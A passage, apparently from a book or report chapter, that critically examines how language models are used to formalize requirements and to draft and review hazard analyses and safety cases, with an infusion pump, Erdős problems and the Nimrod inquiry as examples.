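The proof has two halves, one for each direction. The underscore in each half stands for the assumption, which that half never uses. The half showing that if 5 is prime, then √2 is irrational only cites the library's proof that √2 is irrational.

The same trick works for any two theorems P and Q of a theory. Since the theory proves Q, it also proves "if P, then Q", and since it proves P, it also proves "if Q, then P". All theorems of a theory are therefore provably equivalent in it, whatever they are about. So are all the statements it refutes, because a refuted statement implies anything in the theory.

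Stronger provers make the problem worse because they can prove more statements outright. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the equivalence of 104 pairs of statements that they had judged not equivalent in meaning. With two of the four prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 and 45 pairs.

The pump's two requirements can become equivalent in the same way. If the current software and sensor are fast enough to satisfy both `from_detection` and `from_onset`, Lean can prove each from the other. The difference would matter again if the manufacturer fitted a slower sensor and kept only `from_detection`.

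### BEq and other restrictions on the proof

Lean also has a much stricter notion of sameness, called definitional equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal if they become identical once Lean carries out the calculations and unfolds the definitions. Under this definition, 1 + 1 = 2 is the same statement as 2 = 2, but x + y = z is not the same as y + x = z, so many good translations would fail this test.

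Bidirectional extended definitional equivalence (BEq) is a compromise that limits how one may prove that a reference statement P implies a candidate Q.

1. Lean takes P as given.
2. A search command looks for a single fact, either P or something in the library, that proves Q.
3. If the search fails, a language model tries to prove Q with only eleven permitted proof commands.
4. The proof counts only if the name of P appears in it.

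BEq then repeats the procedure from Q to P and accepts the candidate only if both directions succeed.

The restrictions keep out most bad translations, but also many good ones. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that on ProofNet, BEq accepted no bad translations but recognized only 16% of the good ones, and definitional equality recognized 6%. On miniF2F, BEq recognized 47% of the good translations, and 98% of the translations it accepted were good.

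*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) presents a variant, BEq+, which replaces the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies so anyone can reproduce its results. BEq+ identified 48.3% of the good translations in another collection, compared with 30.9% for the search command alone.

Neither version fully closes the loophole. Some permitted commands can prove Q from the library without using P, and a proof can mention P by name without needing it. Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs of statements with different meanings, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. They chose many of the pairs to exploit this weakness and included all ten that BEq+ had already got wrong on a benchmark, so the result doesn't estimate BEq+'s usual error rate.

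Li and colleagues propose defining the permitted steps by how they change a statement. A step may rearrange its logic, replace an expression by using an equation or equivalence from the library, change its variables, or weaken it in a few specified ways. Their programs then check whether the finished proof relies on the assumption. The version that searches for proofs by itself accepted none of the 100 pairs. On a benchmark, it recognized 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, slightly more than BEq+'s 61.8%.

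A second program audits proofs written by a language model. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, and it accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs with any prompt. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, since all 104 pairs were originally labeled "equivalent" and Li and colleagues reconsidered 88 of them because their own programs had not accepted them. People made every final decision, but a pair that the audit had wrongly accepted was less likely to be reconsidered.

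Like VerusEval's comparisons, all these methods depend on a correct reference, but more than half of the ProofNet references in the audit were unfaithful. A manufacturer formalizing a new pump requirement usually has no reference.

### Provability fingerprints

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, offer a method that needs no reference. They call it Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting.

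1. A language model reads the text and proposes probes, which are related statements, and predicts how each should relate to the text. For example, the text should imply some probes and not others.
2. A second model translates the probes into Lean.
3. For each probe, Lean spends up to 30 seconds trying to prove that the candidate translation implies the probe, or that the probe implies the candidate.
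4. A program compares the resulting pattern, the fingerprint, with the predicted one and flags the candidate if they differ too much.

One example is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. A candidate translation left out the word "closed". A probe about the function 1/x exposed the omission, because 1/x is continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1 but not uniformly continuous there.

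Other probes check for swapped quantifiers (such as "for every x there is a y" in place of "there is one y that works for every x"), altered conclusions and changed number types. Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on a benchmark of paired text and Lean statements. They report 2,183 pairs, but their breakdown adds up to 2,132. The method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. When a language model was asked to judge the translations directly, it detected 63.3% of the unfaithful ones at the same false-positive rate.

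In a separate test on real translations, 19.4% of one translator's outputs were unfaithful. If the benchmark rates held there, checking 1,000 translations would correctly flag about 174, wrongly flag about 24, and miss about 20 unfaithful ones.

This method has the same problem with provable equivalence, because Mohammad and Sheikh define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to the translations competent mathematicians would accept. Their own example is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches a maximum. One of their unfaithful translations states that for every point in the set there is a point where the function is at least as large. That is trivially true, because the second point can be the same as the first. Since the original theorem is also true, the two are provably equivalent, and the trivial version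 counts as faithful under their definition.

The fingerprints have the same weakness. If a candidate is a theorem, every probe implies it, and it implies exactly the probes that are also theorems. If the prover found every proof, all theorems would have the same fingerprint, so the method can separate two true statements only when the prover fails to find a proof in time. The method is more reliable for false translations, such as the one about open intervals, but the 89.6% doesn't show how much of its success came from those. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of the remaining false alarms, but stronger provers would also make true statements harder to tell apart.

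They also prove a guarantee. If each probe has at least a probability α of exposing an error, then

k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ)

probes will expose it with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided the prover never misses a proof. Real provers do miss some. If the prover misses a share η of the proofs it should find, the guaranteed probability falls to

1 − δ − kη.

Mohammad and Sheikh use k = 32 probes and estimate η at about 0.07. With these figures the bound is

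1 − δ − 32 × 0.07 = 1 − δ − 2.24 = −1.24 − δ.

At this failure rate, any budget above 14 probes guarantees only that a probability is at least some negative number, which is an empty guarantee, whatever the value of δ. The method may still work, because the calculation is very pessimistic and treats a single missed proof as spoiling the whole check. But the case for the method then depends on the measurements, which are less impressive for changed types of number, where it detected only 66% of the errors.

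In one of their case studies, Mohammad and Sheikh's method passed a false statement as faithful. The source theorem says that if a homomorphism between two groups (a map that respects their operations) sends only the identity to the identity, it sends different elements to different elements. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. The fingerprint showed no difference, although a separate check of the types caught the change. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a matter of convention that provability can't reveal, but the theorem is false for monoids. The map that sends a pair of non-negative whole numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

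### Comparing the text and the formal statement phrase by phrase

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, ask a reviewer to link each phrase of the text to the matching part of the Lean statement, label every link, and record any phrase that has no counterpart. One unfaithful link makes the whole translation unfaithful. The labels help an engineer see what to fix, which a single verdict on the whole statement doesn't. For the pump, the method might give this result.

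| Phrase in the report | Part of the formal statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "stops" | The software sends a motor-off command | Unfaithful, because a command is not a stop |
| "within 2 seconds" | At most 2,000 milliseconds | Faithful |
| "of detecting" | The clock starts at the first high reading | Undecidable until somebody defines "detecting" |
| "over-infusion" | A reading above 120% of the set rate | Undecidable without the requirements document |

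The labels often depend on text elsewhere in the document. Feng and colleagues give the example of a linear algebra textbook whose author explains early on that the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. A Lean version of a later theorem covered only the complex numbers, a mistake nobody could find from the theorem alone.

Four experts spent about eight person-months building the FaithAlign benchmark, which has 460 items and 4,982 labeled links. Of the 460 items, 296 are unfaithful. Feng and colleagues gave eight models the statements with all the context they needed. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects, but its F1 score was only 47.8%.

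Its verdicts on whole statements were much better, with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful items. It usually noticed that something was wrong, but it identified every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. An engineer who repaired only the defects it listed would often end up using a specification that still contained others.

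These figures partly reflect how the benchmark scores an answer. Each predicted link can match only one of the experts' links, so a model that covers two neighboring defects with one broad link gets credit for only one. Such merging explains about a third of the links the leading models missed. In most of the other cases, the model left out at least one of the two phrases.

Feng and colleagues also removed the surrounding text and unstated assumptions from 146 items. In 85 of them, nobody could then tell whether the translation was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognized this in only 28.2% of those cases and gave a definite verdict in the rest. When given the context for each reading, it judged both correctly in 96.9% of cases, so the mathematics was not the obstacle. Without that context, it had apparently made its own assumption about what was missing.

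The same problem occurs outside mathematics. *Know Your Limits*, a study of reasoning about real contracts, reports that language models often rely on assumptions that the contract doesn't contain. A model asked whether the pump specification is faithful may likewise assume one meaning of "detecting" without mentioning that other readings are possible.

### Scoring several readings and asking the user

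A translator can also produce several readings and ask the writer to choose one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) introduces Monty, a tool that does this for assertions, which are conditions a program should satisfy at a given point.

1. A language model writes five candidate translations of the assertion.
2. A testing program runs the code on many inputs to find out whether each candidate holds.
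3. A language model describes each candidate in ordinary language and checks whether every clause of the description appears in the original, and the reverse. It gives a score between −1 and 1, and Monty averages eight such scores.
4. Monty discards candidates that score below 0.6. Of the rest, it keeps the best one that passed the tests and the best one that failed them.
5. If both kinds remain, Monty looks for a concrete case on which they disagree and asks the user what should happen.

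Monty keeps a candidate that failed the tests because the code may be wrong, in which case that candidate reveals the bug.

On 416 assertions about Java classes, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder was right 75.0% of the time on its first attempt. When it worked through Monty, 91.6% of the assertions it returned were right. Most of this gain came from withholding doubtful answers, since the number of correct assertions rose only from 312 to 315. Withholding them is still useful because an engineer can write a missing specification by hand but may not notice a wrong one.

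Monty did much worse on 66 assertions that Liu and colleagues deliberately made wrong. Of the translations it returned, 61.3% were correct with the larger model, GPT-oss, but only 5 of 22 with Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased toward assertions that look valid, a bias much like silent correction.

The questions to the user have had little testing. They came up only nine times in the 416 tasks with each model, and a program that knew the right answer replied in place of the user.

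A concrete case is a good way to check a specification with somebody who can't read Lean. For the pump, the question could be: "Over-infusion begins at 0 seconds, the sensor detects it at 10 seconds and the motor stops at 11 seconds. Has the pump met the requirement?" The answer is yes under `from_detection` and no under `from_onset`. A nurse or a safety engineer can say which reading is acceptable, but somebody has to think of both first.

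### Proving a different problem from the one intended

AI provers have already solved problems slightly different from the ones people intended. In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online list of Erdős's questions. In the discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was right.

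Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three coauthors, apparently remained open.

Erdős did ask the easier question, in two problem collections from 1997, so the formal statement was not simply a mistranslation. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder question and left something out. The statement matched one of Erdős's texts, but perhaps not what he intended.

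A larger study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such cases are common. In December 2025, the researchers ran an AI system on 700 problems that the list marked as open. The system wrote its solutions in ordinary language, and a first automatic check left 212 that might be right. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

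| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 answered the wrong question, often a trivial one. Most often, the system had misread a technical term because nobody had told it the list's conventions. In other cases, the list or Erdős had left out a condition. The share of solutions that answer the wrong question would probably be lower for textbook problems, since open problems that turn out to be easy are more likely to contain a mistake.

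Feng, Trinh and colleagues point out that formal proof would not have caught these errors, because each solution was correct for the problem it addressed. But a formal statement has a single reading, which an expert can inspect. A surprisingly short proof is also a warning that the statement may not mean what was intended. Buzzard remarked on how short the solution to problem 124 was. Similarly, an engineer whose prover verifies a demanding safety requirement within seconds has reason to reread the requirement.

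The error can be in the original source, as Problem 75 shows. The system correctly solved a nontrivial problem, which the list had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then noticed that Erdős's own wording was flawed. Comparing the solution with its source could not have revealed the flaw, because the two agreed. Similarly, a perfect translation of the pump report would measure time from detection, even if the patient's safety depends on the time since the over-infusion began.

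## Hazard analyses and safety cases

The pump report has no time limit measured from the start of an over-infusion. Engineers look for such gaps through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. They then use evidence to build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Language models can draft both hazard analyses and safety cases. The fair comparison for their drafts is with the documents people actually write, some of which have been very bad.

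### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the Haddon-Cave Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise, according to an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

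*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech, reports that the Nimrod's original manufacturers wrote the safety case without help from the crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base, few of whom knew it existed. The manufacturers left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

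Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long and repetitive, sometimes to justify the invoice or to give the report a "thud factor". Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote them to a fixed format, and tried to show that a system was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be. Auditors checked the process but neglected the content. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had made many of the same complaints years earlier.

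The two inquiries show that expensive safety cases written by people can be hollow, but not how common hollow ones are, because both inquiries followed fatal accidents. A language model has had no contact with the equipment either, and it can add impressive detail at almost no cost.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them.

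### How STPA finds hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older methods concentrate on component failures, while STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STPA's four steps, which would look like this for the pump.

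1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as over-infusion.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. A nurse sets the rate, the software drives the motor, and the flow sensor reports to the software.
3. Examine every control action for ways in which it could be unsafe.
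4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a hazard could arise without one.

In step 3, the analyst considers four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the motor-off command.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The software never sends the command during over-infusion |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The software stops the motor during normal delivery of a drug that the patient can't do without |
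| Too early, too late or out of order | The software sends the command 12 seconds after the over-infusion begins |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software lets the motor restart before anyone has fixed the fault |

In one possible loss scenario for the late command, the flow sensor takes 10 seconds to detect over-infusion. Nothing has failed, because the sensor and the software both work as designed. Engineers can use this scenario to derive the missing requirement, a time limit measured from the onset of over-infusion.

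The work grows quickly. A system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and, with four types of loss scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios. Much of the work is repetitive writing in a fixed format, so it is an obvious task to give a language model.

### A small safety case for the pump

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which shows each claim and what supports it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists its main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. A context element states the conditions under which a claim should hold. In a diagram, each type of element has its own shape and arrows connect the elements, but the same argument can be written as a table.

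| Label | Element | Content | Supported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The pump is acceptably safe from over-infusion | S1 |
| C1 | Context | Adult hospital wards between 15 and 30 °C | |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about detecting over-infusion and stopping the motor | G2, G3 |
| G2 | Goal | The pump detects over-infusion before it can harm the patient | Nothing yet |
| G3 | Goal | The pump stops within 2 seconds of detection | Sn1, Sn2 |
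| Sn1 | Solution | Log of 20 test runs at 22 °C | |
| Sn2 | Solution | Proof that the software sends a motor-off command within 2,000 milliseconds | |

G2 is undeveloped, which GSN marks with a hollow diamond.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of the argument. It can count against the claim itself, as when a hospital reports a pump that kept running for nine seconds after detection. It can also weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, all 20 runs took place at 22 °C, so they are weak evidence of how the pump behaves in a ward at 30 °C.

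A program can check that every goal in this argument leads to a solution, that no two elements share a label, and that no goal depends on itself. It would flag G2. But if someone attached the test log to G2, the program would find the structure complete, even though the log doesn't support G2 because it records only how fast the pump stops after detection and not how long detection takes.

Haddon-Cave warns that a large diagram can hide this difference. He has seen GSN drawings yards long, and he cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's observation that complex, colorful diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident. He also warns that an author who starts from the goal "the system is safe" may fit the reasoning to that conclusion.

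### What models produce when they derive hazards

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a control diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system from the STPA handbook, along with eight losses and eight hazards. They asked the model for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and annotators who knew STPA rated the results.

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
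|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The near-perfect result for loss scenarios is misleading. The handbook chapter uses several systems as examples, so the list of hazards included a satellite that can't collect data and a nuclear power plant that releases dangerous materials. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 led to hazards from unrelated systems. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, although the paper defines a scenario as incorrect if it does not involve the system or its environment. By that definition, at most 27 of the 50 were correct and useful.

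Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the ratings by correctly pointing out that STPA allows scenarios that start from a hazard and involve no unsafe control action, but the hazard still has to belong to the system. The people who prepared the input caused part of the problem by supplying the irrelevant hazards. The annotators' approval is more worrying because the proposed safeguard is an engineer's review of everything the model writes.

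The unsafe control actions all concerned the brakes, probably because each one had to name a control action from the diagram, but their links to hazards could still be wrong. One example in the paper describes a braking unit that doesn't engage automatic braking when required, and links this to aircraft flying too close together, even though wheel brakes have no effect in flight. A program that only checked whether every unsafe control action is linked to a hazard would accept this example.

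The same team built software that records which losses each hazard can cause, so that an engineer can trace a requirement back to the harm it should prevent. They tested whether a model could suggest these links, using 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five handbook systems. The model found every link in the handbook, and the published rates imply that it added nine more. At least one addition was right, because the handbook omits the obvious link between unnecessary radiation exposure of a nonpatient and physical injury to a nonpatient. But the rates also imply that the model linked all 21 pairs for a military aviation system, so its F1 score of 95% on that system does not show that it can reject a bad link.

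Other developers use ordinary software to enforce the structure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool in which a language model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, which prevents it from leaving out a type.

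However, the table is complete only for the control structure that the model proposed. Across three systems, including an infusion pump, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45, although both had worked through every slot. If a model leaves the nurse out of the control structure, the program creates no slots for the nurse's possible mistakes, so the table looks complete without them.

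A slot marked "not applicable" can also have no analysis behind it. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, eight answers broke off before the end, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. The tool kept a record of this, but a reader who sees only the table might assume that somebody had considered those cases and ruled them out.

### Drafting arguments and proposing defeaters

A model can draft a whole safety case from a pattern, an argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. A pattern for the pump might read "[Hazard] is acceptable because [measure] controls it, as [evidence] shows." According to Yu and colleagues, Oluwafemi Odu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o generate safety cases from such patterns, written as logical rules. Odu's team later applied the method to Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. The Apollo safety case covers the component that predicts how other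 road users will move. The human-written version that Yu and colleagues adapted has 38 elements and 41 links.

Odu and colleagues (2025) compared model output with assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarizes the output as "relatively good", but not good enough to certify a critical system without human help. An assurance case pattern supplies most of the structure in advance, so a well-formed draft does little to show that the measures and evidence the model chose support the claims.

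Models can also propose defeaters, which are objections to a safety case's argument. This seems a better use of an unreliable model, because a bad objection wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a bad supporting argument may let a dangerous product through. Reviewers still have to tell good objections from bad ones.

Rohlinger and colleagues analyzed 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two real safety cases, 75 for a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had rated each defeater on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. A rating of 0 meant that the part was missing or unusable, 1 that it was generic, and 2 that it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa,

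κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching ratings and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer used each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

The reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases (56%) when they rated GPT-4's reasons why the cruise-control flaws mattered. One gave the top rating 55 times and the other 50 times, so chance would have produced about 57% agreement, and kappa was −0.02. Across the three parts and both safety cases, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. Each reviewer considered at least about two thirds of the reasons specific and reasonable, but they often chose different ones.

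Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the defeaters that the reviewers had rated alike, and tested it on 92 others, nearly all of them disputed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, but the scoring seems very lenient. For the cruise-control reasons, one version of the program matched one reviewer in 50% of cases and the other in 56%, yet 92% counted as correct in its combined score, apparently because agreement with either reviewer was enough. The same version gave the top rating to 169 of the 184 flaws and reasons in the test, compared with 102 and 125 for the reviewers, so it would save a safety engineer little work.

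Some generated defeaters have almost no specific content. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 review the Apollo safety case, and it flagged one set of operational testing logs that supported two different goals. Its defeater was that the logs may be insufficient if they don't cover both design and operational scenarios. The shared log was worth checking, but the model identified no missing scenario, and almost the same objection would apply to any log. A useful defeater for the pump would specify the untested ward temperature.

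### Models that review safety cases

Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers of four human-written assurance cases. Each model judged whether a reader could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was clear and complete, and whether it was convincing. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each combination, this produced 960 reviews.

One of the cases covered an infusion pump for patient-controlled pain relief. Two of its goals had the label G3. The goal that over-infusion is mitigated had no support, while the goal that under-infusion is mitigated had subgoals and evidence beneath it.

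DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the over-infusion goal lacked evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that the under-infusion goal lacked it too. Yu and colleagues attribute this error to the duplicated label, which apparently led the model to confuse the two goals. If an engineer acted on the false report, the manufacturer might repeat work it had already done on under-infusion. In one of its reviews, GPT-4.1 listed all five labels that occurred twice, but none of the models did this consistently. An ordinary program can find every duplicate, so it makes sense to fix the labels before a model reads the argument.

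No answer key existed for these safety cases, so true-positive and false-positive rates couldn't be calculated. Instead, one assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). When the prompt included a worked example, DeepSeek-R1's reviews scored better for informativeness (averaging between 1.1 and 1.3 on the four criteria) than for usefulness (between 1.9 and 3.0).

The models also scored the safety cases. Their agreement on individual cases was close to chance, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between −0.16 and 0.15. Their average scores were still similar, mostly around 3 on the same scale, so an average over several models would look more reliable than it was.

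The models did best on structure. They had more trouble with completeness, partly because they received only the argument and not the documents it cited. They sometimes reported valid references to these documents as problems. Newer models would probably make fewer labeling mistakes, but no model can tell whether a test log supports a goal without the log.

### A tool that analyzes itself

Tetteh and colleagues point out that a hazard analysis tool can itself cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. They therefore used their STPA tool to analyze its own design. The analysis identified hazards such as unlogged model calls, unnoticed changes of model version, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. From these hazards they derived eight governance principles, including logging every call and blocking reports from being sent until their errors are resolved.

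Tetteh and colleagues then tested whether models would arrive at the same principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. They conclude that the principles follow from the tool's design and that a capable model can find them.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the prompt already contained the eight principles. The prompt can't explain everything, since the GPT models covered none of the eight when they analyzed three physical systems with the same prompt. A run with no principles in the prompt provides better evidence. In that run, the GPT models covered six of the eight for the tool itself, more than they did with the full set. Tetteh and colleagues report that an earlier test had suggested that adding the full set sharply increased coverage, but that the effect disappeared when they repeated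 the test with fixed settings.

The measure is crude because a program counts a principle as covered if certain words appear in the analysis. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the count rose from three to eight.

Self-analysis can find some real problems. A description of the tool can reveal a missing log, and a program can flag vague words such as "adequate" in a safety requirement. Explicit rules also improve the model's answers. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations and overconfident verdicts. Adding 21 rules for safety analysis to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

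A model is much less likely to find errors caused by its own ignorance. Suppose it doesn't know that a blocked drug line takes longer to detect at low flow rates. It will leave this hazard out of the pump analysis, and it won't notice the omission when it reviews the analysis. Its review of the tool won't help either, because every log and version number will be in order.

A second model helps only if it has information that the first one lacks. Comparing their answers is also difficult. Tetteh and colleagues first matched hazards by their labels, which made models appear to disagree completely whenever they used different names for the same hazard. They then divided the number of words that two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both, and counted a score above 0.4 as a match. This missed many paraphrases, such as "too much drug" and "over-infusion", and a comparison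 based on meaning raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. Even if two models agree completely, they may both have missed a hazard.

No safety engineers have independently scored these analyses. Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important missing evidence and present the tool as an aid to expert review.

### Persuasive paperwork without understanding

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that a safety case exists to demonstrate and communicate understanding, and objects to judging automation mainly by how many documents it produces. The people who approve a system have to understand its risks well enough to take responsibility for them. A model can produce a coherent case that nobody involved understands, and automation may then only mass-produce "persuasive paperwork".

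Part of the argument is psychological. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, and a fluent document can add to their overconfidence. Drafting and discussing a safety argument can reduce it, because engineers challenge one another and notice unexpected problems. Bloomfield worries that reviewers will do less of this when they receive a finished draft. He also warns that generated arguments may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice and may not reflect how people actually use the system.

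The Nimrod example supports Bloomfield's view of what a safety case is for, but it also weakens the argument against automation. People wrote the Nimrod safety case without involving the crews who understood the aircraft best, so human authorship doesn't guarantee understanding. There is also little direct evidence that automation makes the problem worse. Bloomfield cites research on beginners who program with AI and acknowledges that safety work is different.

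He does not reject automation either. His own team built a program that assembles safety cases from reusable theories, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether a theory is valid and applies to the system. He accepts that this may not save effort if suitable theories don't exist, or if checking a theory takes as much work as checking the whole case.

Bloomfield proposes that the people responsible for a decision write down what they understand, what they doubt and why their understanding is sufficient. Others could then test that understanding, for example by giving a reviewer a plausible argument with a planted flaw or asking the reviewer to defend the safety case without the software. An engineer who approves the pump should be able to explain why tests at 22 °C are enough for a ward at 30 °C, or admit that they aren't. The proposal is at an early stage, and nobody has yet tested whether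 such statements lead to better decisions.

### Drafting from evidence

The strongest reply to Bloomfield is that much safety work consists of searching, linking and updating, which takes experts away from the difficult judgments. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for medical devices. Whenever a manufacturer changes a device, engineers have to find every affected hazard, requirement and test. The cost of this work also matters to patients. In a survey the paper cites, 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing products from the European market.

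One proposal is that a model should draft small items, each linked to its supporting evidence. One example is an infusion pump whose manufacturer has changed how the software detects an occlusion, a blockage in the drug line.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Draft statement | A late alarm may leave the patient with too little drug and no timely response from staff |
| Reason | The new detection threshold may delay the alarm at low flow rates |
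| Evidence | The timing requirement, an earlier analysis of occlusions, an alarm test and a complaint about a late alarm |
| Assumption | Staff rely mainly on the alarm to notice a blockage |
| Warning | Someone must check the sources for low flow rates, and the item may duplicate an existing one |
| Expert's decision | Merge it with the existing item, because the change adds a new cause |

This format makes several failures easier to notice, because an invented test would have no supporting document and an outdated requirement would have an old version number. The complaint ties the analysis to what happened in a hospital, which partly addresses Bloomfield's concern about losing touch with practice. It might also supply the fact about low flow rates that a model would miss without source documents.

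A linked source may still not fully support the statement. The alarm test, for example, may cover only high flow rates. Experts would therefore rate whether each source supports its statement fully, partly or not at all, or contradicts it. They would also have to identify hazards for which the company has no documents.

Most research doesn't test this way of working. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 38 mainly used prompting without substantial use of outside documents, 15 relied mainly on retrieving documents, and 26 discussed ideas without a full implementation. Few of the papers dealt directly with medical devices, and many used public examples that the models may have seen in training.

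Models can plausibly widen coverage, since a model found a link missing from the STPA handbook, and a program can make sure that nobody skips a type of unsafe action. There is less evidence that models save experts time, because somebody has to read everything they propose. Gangopadhyay and colleagues haven't yet tested their approach. They plan to compare it with simple prompting and with document retrieval alone, using unpublished devices and reference analyses by experts. They would measure how many of the experts' hazards each method finds, how many unsupported claims it makes, and how long the review takes.

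That comparison would measure the quality of the documents and the effort behind them, but it wouldn't fully answer Bloomfield. To do so, the researchers could also take the software away at the end and ask the engineers to explain the pump's main hazards and the weakest steps in its safety case.

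## How well human and machine reviewers detect fabricated rigor

A regulator who receives the pump file has to decide how far to trust it, usually without having seen the work behind it. The regulator can ask an expert or a language model to review the file, but whether the review exposes an invented test log depends partly on which question the reviewer tries to answer.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

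| Task | Question about the pump's test log |
|---|---|
| Recognizing machine-written prose | Did a language model write the text around the log? |
| Finding errors | Does the reported average match the 20 stopping times? |
| Finding invented evidence | Did anyone run the pump 20 times? |

Knowing who wrote the prose doesn't answer the other two questions. Even a perfect detector of machine-written prose would flag an accurate report that a model wrote about 20 real pump runs, and it would pass a report in which a technician typed 20 plausible times by hand without ever switching on the pump.

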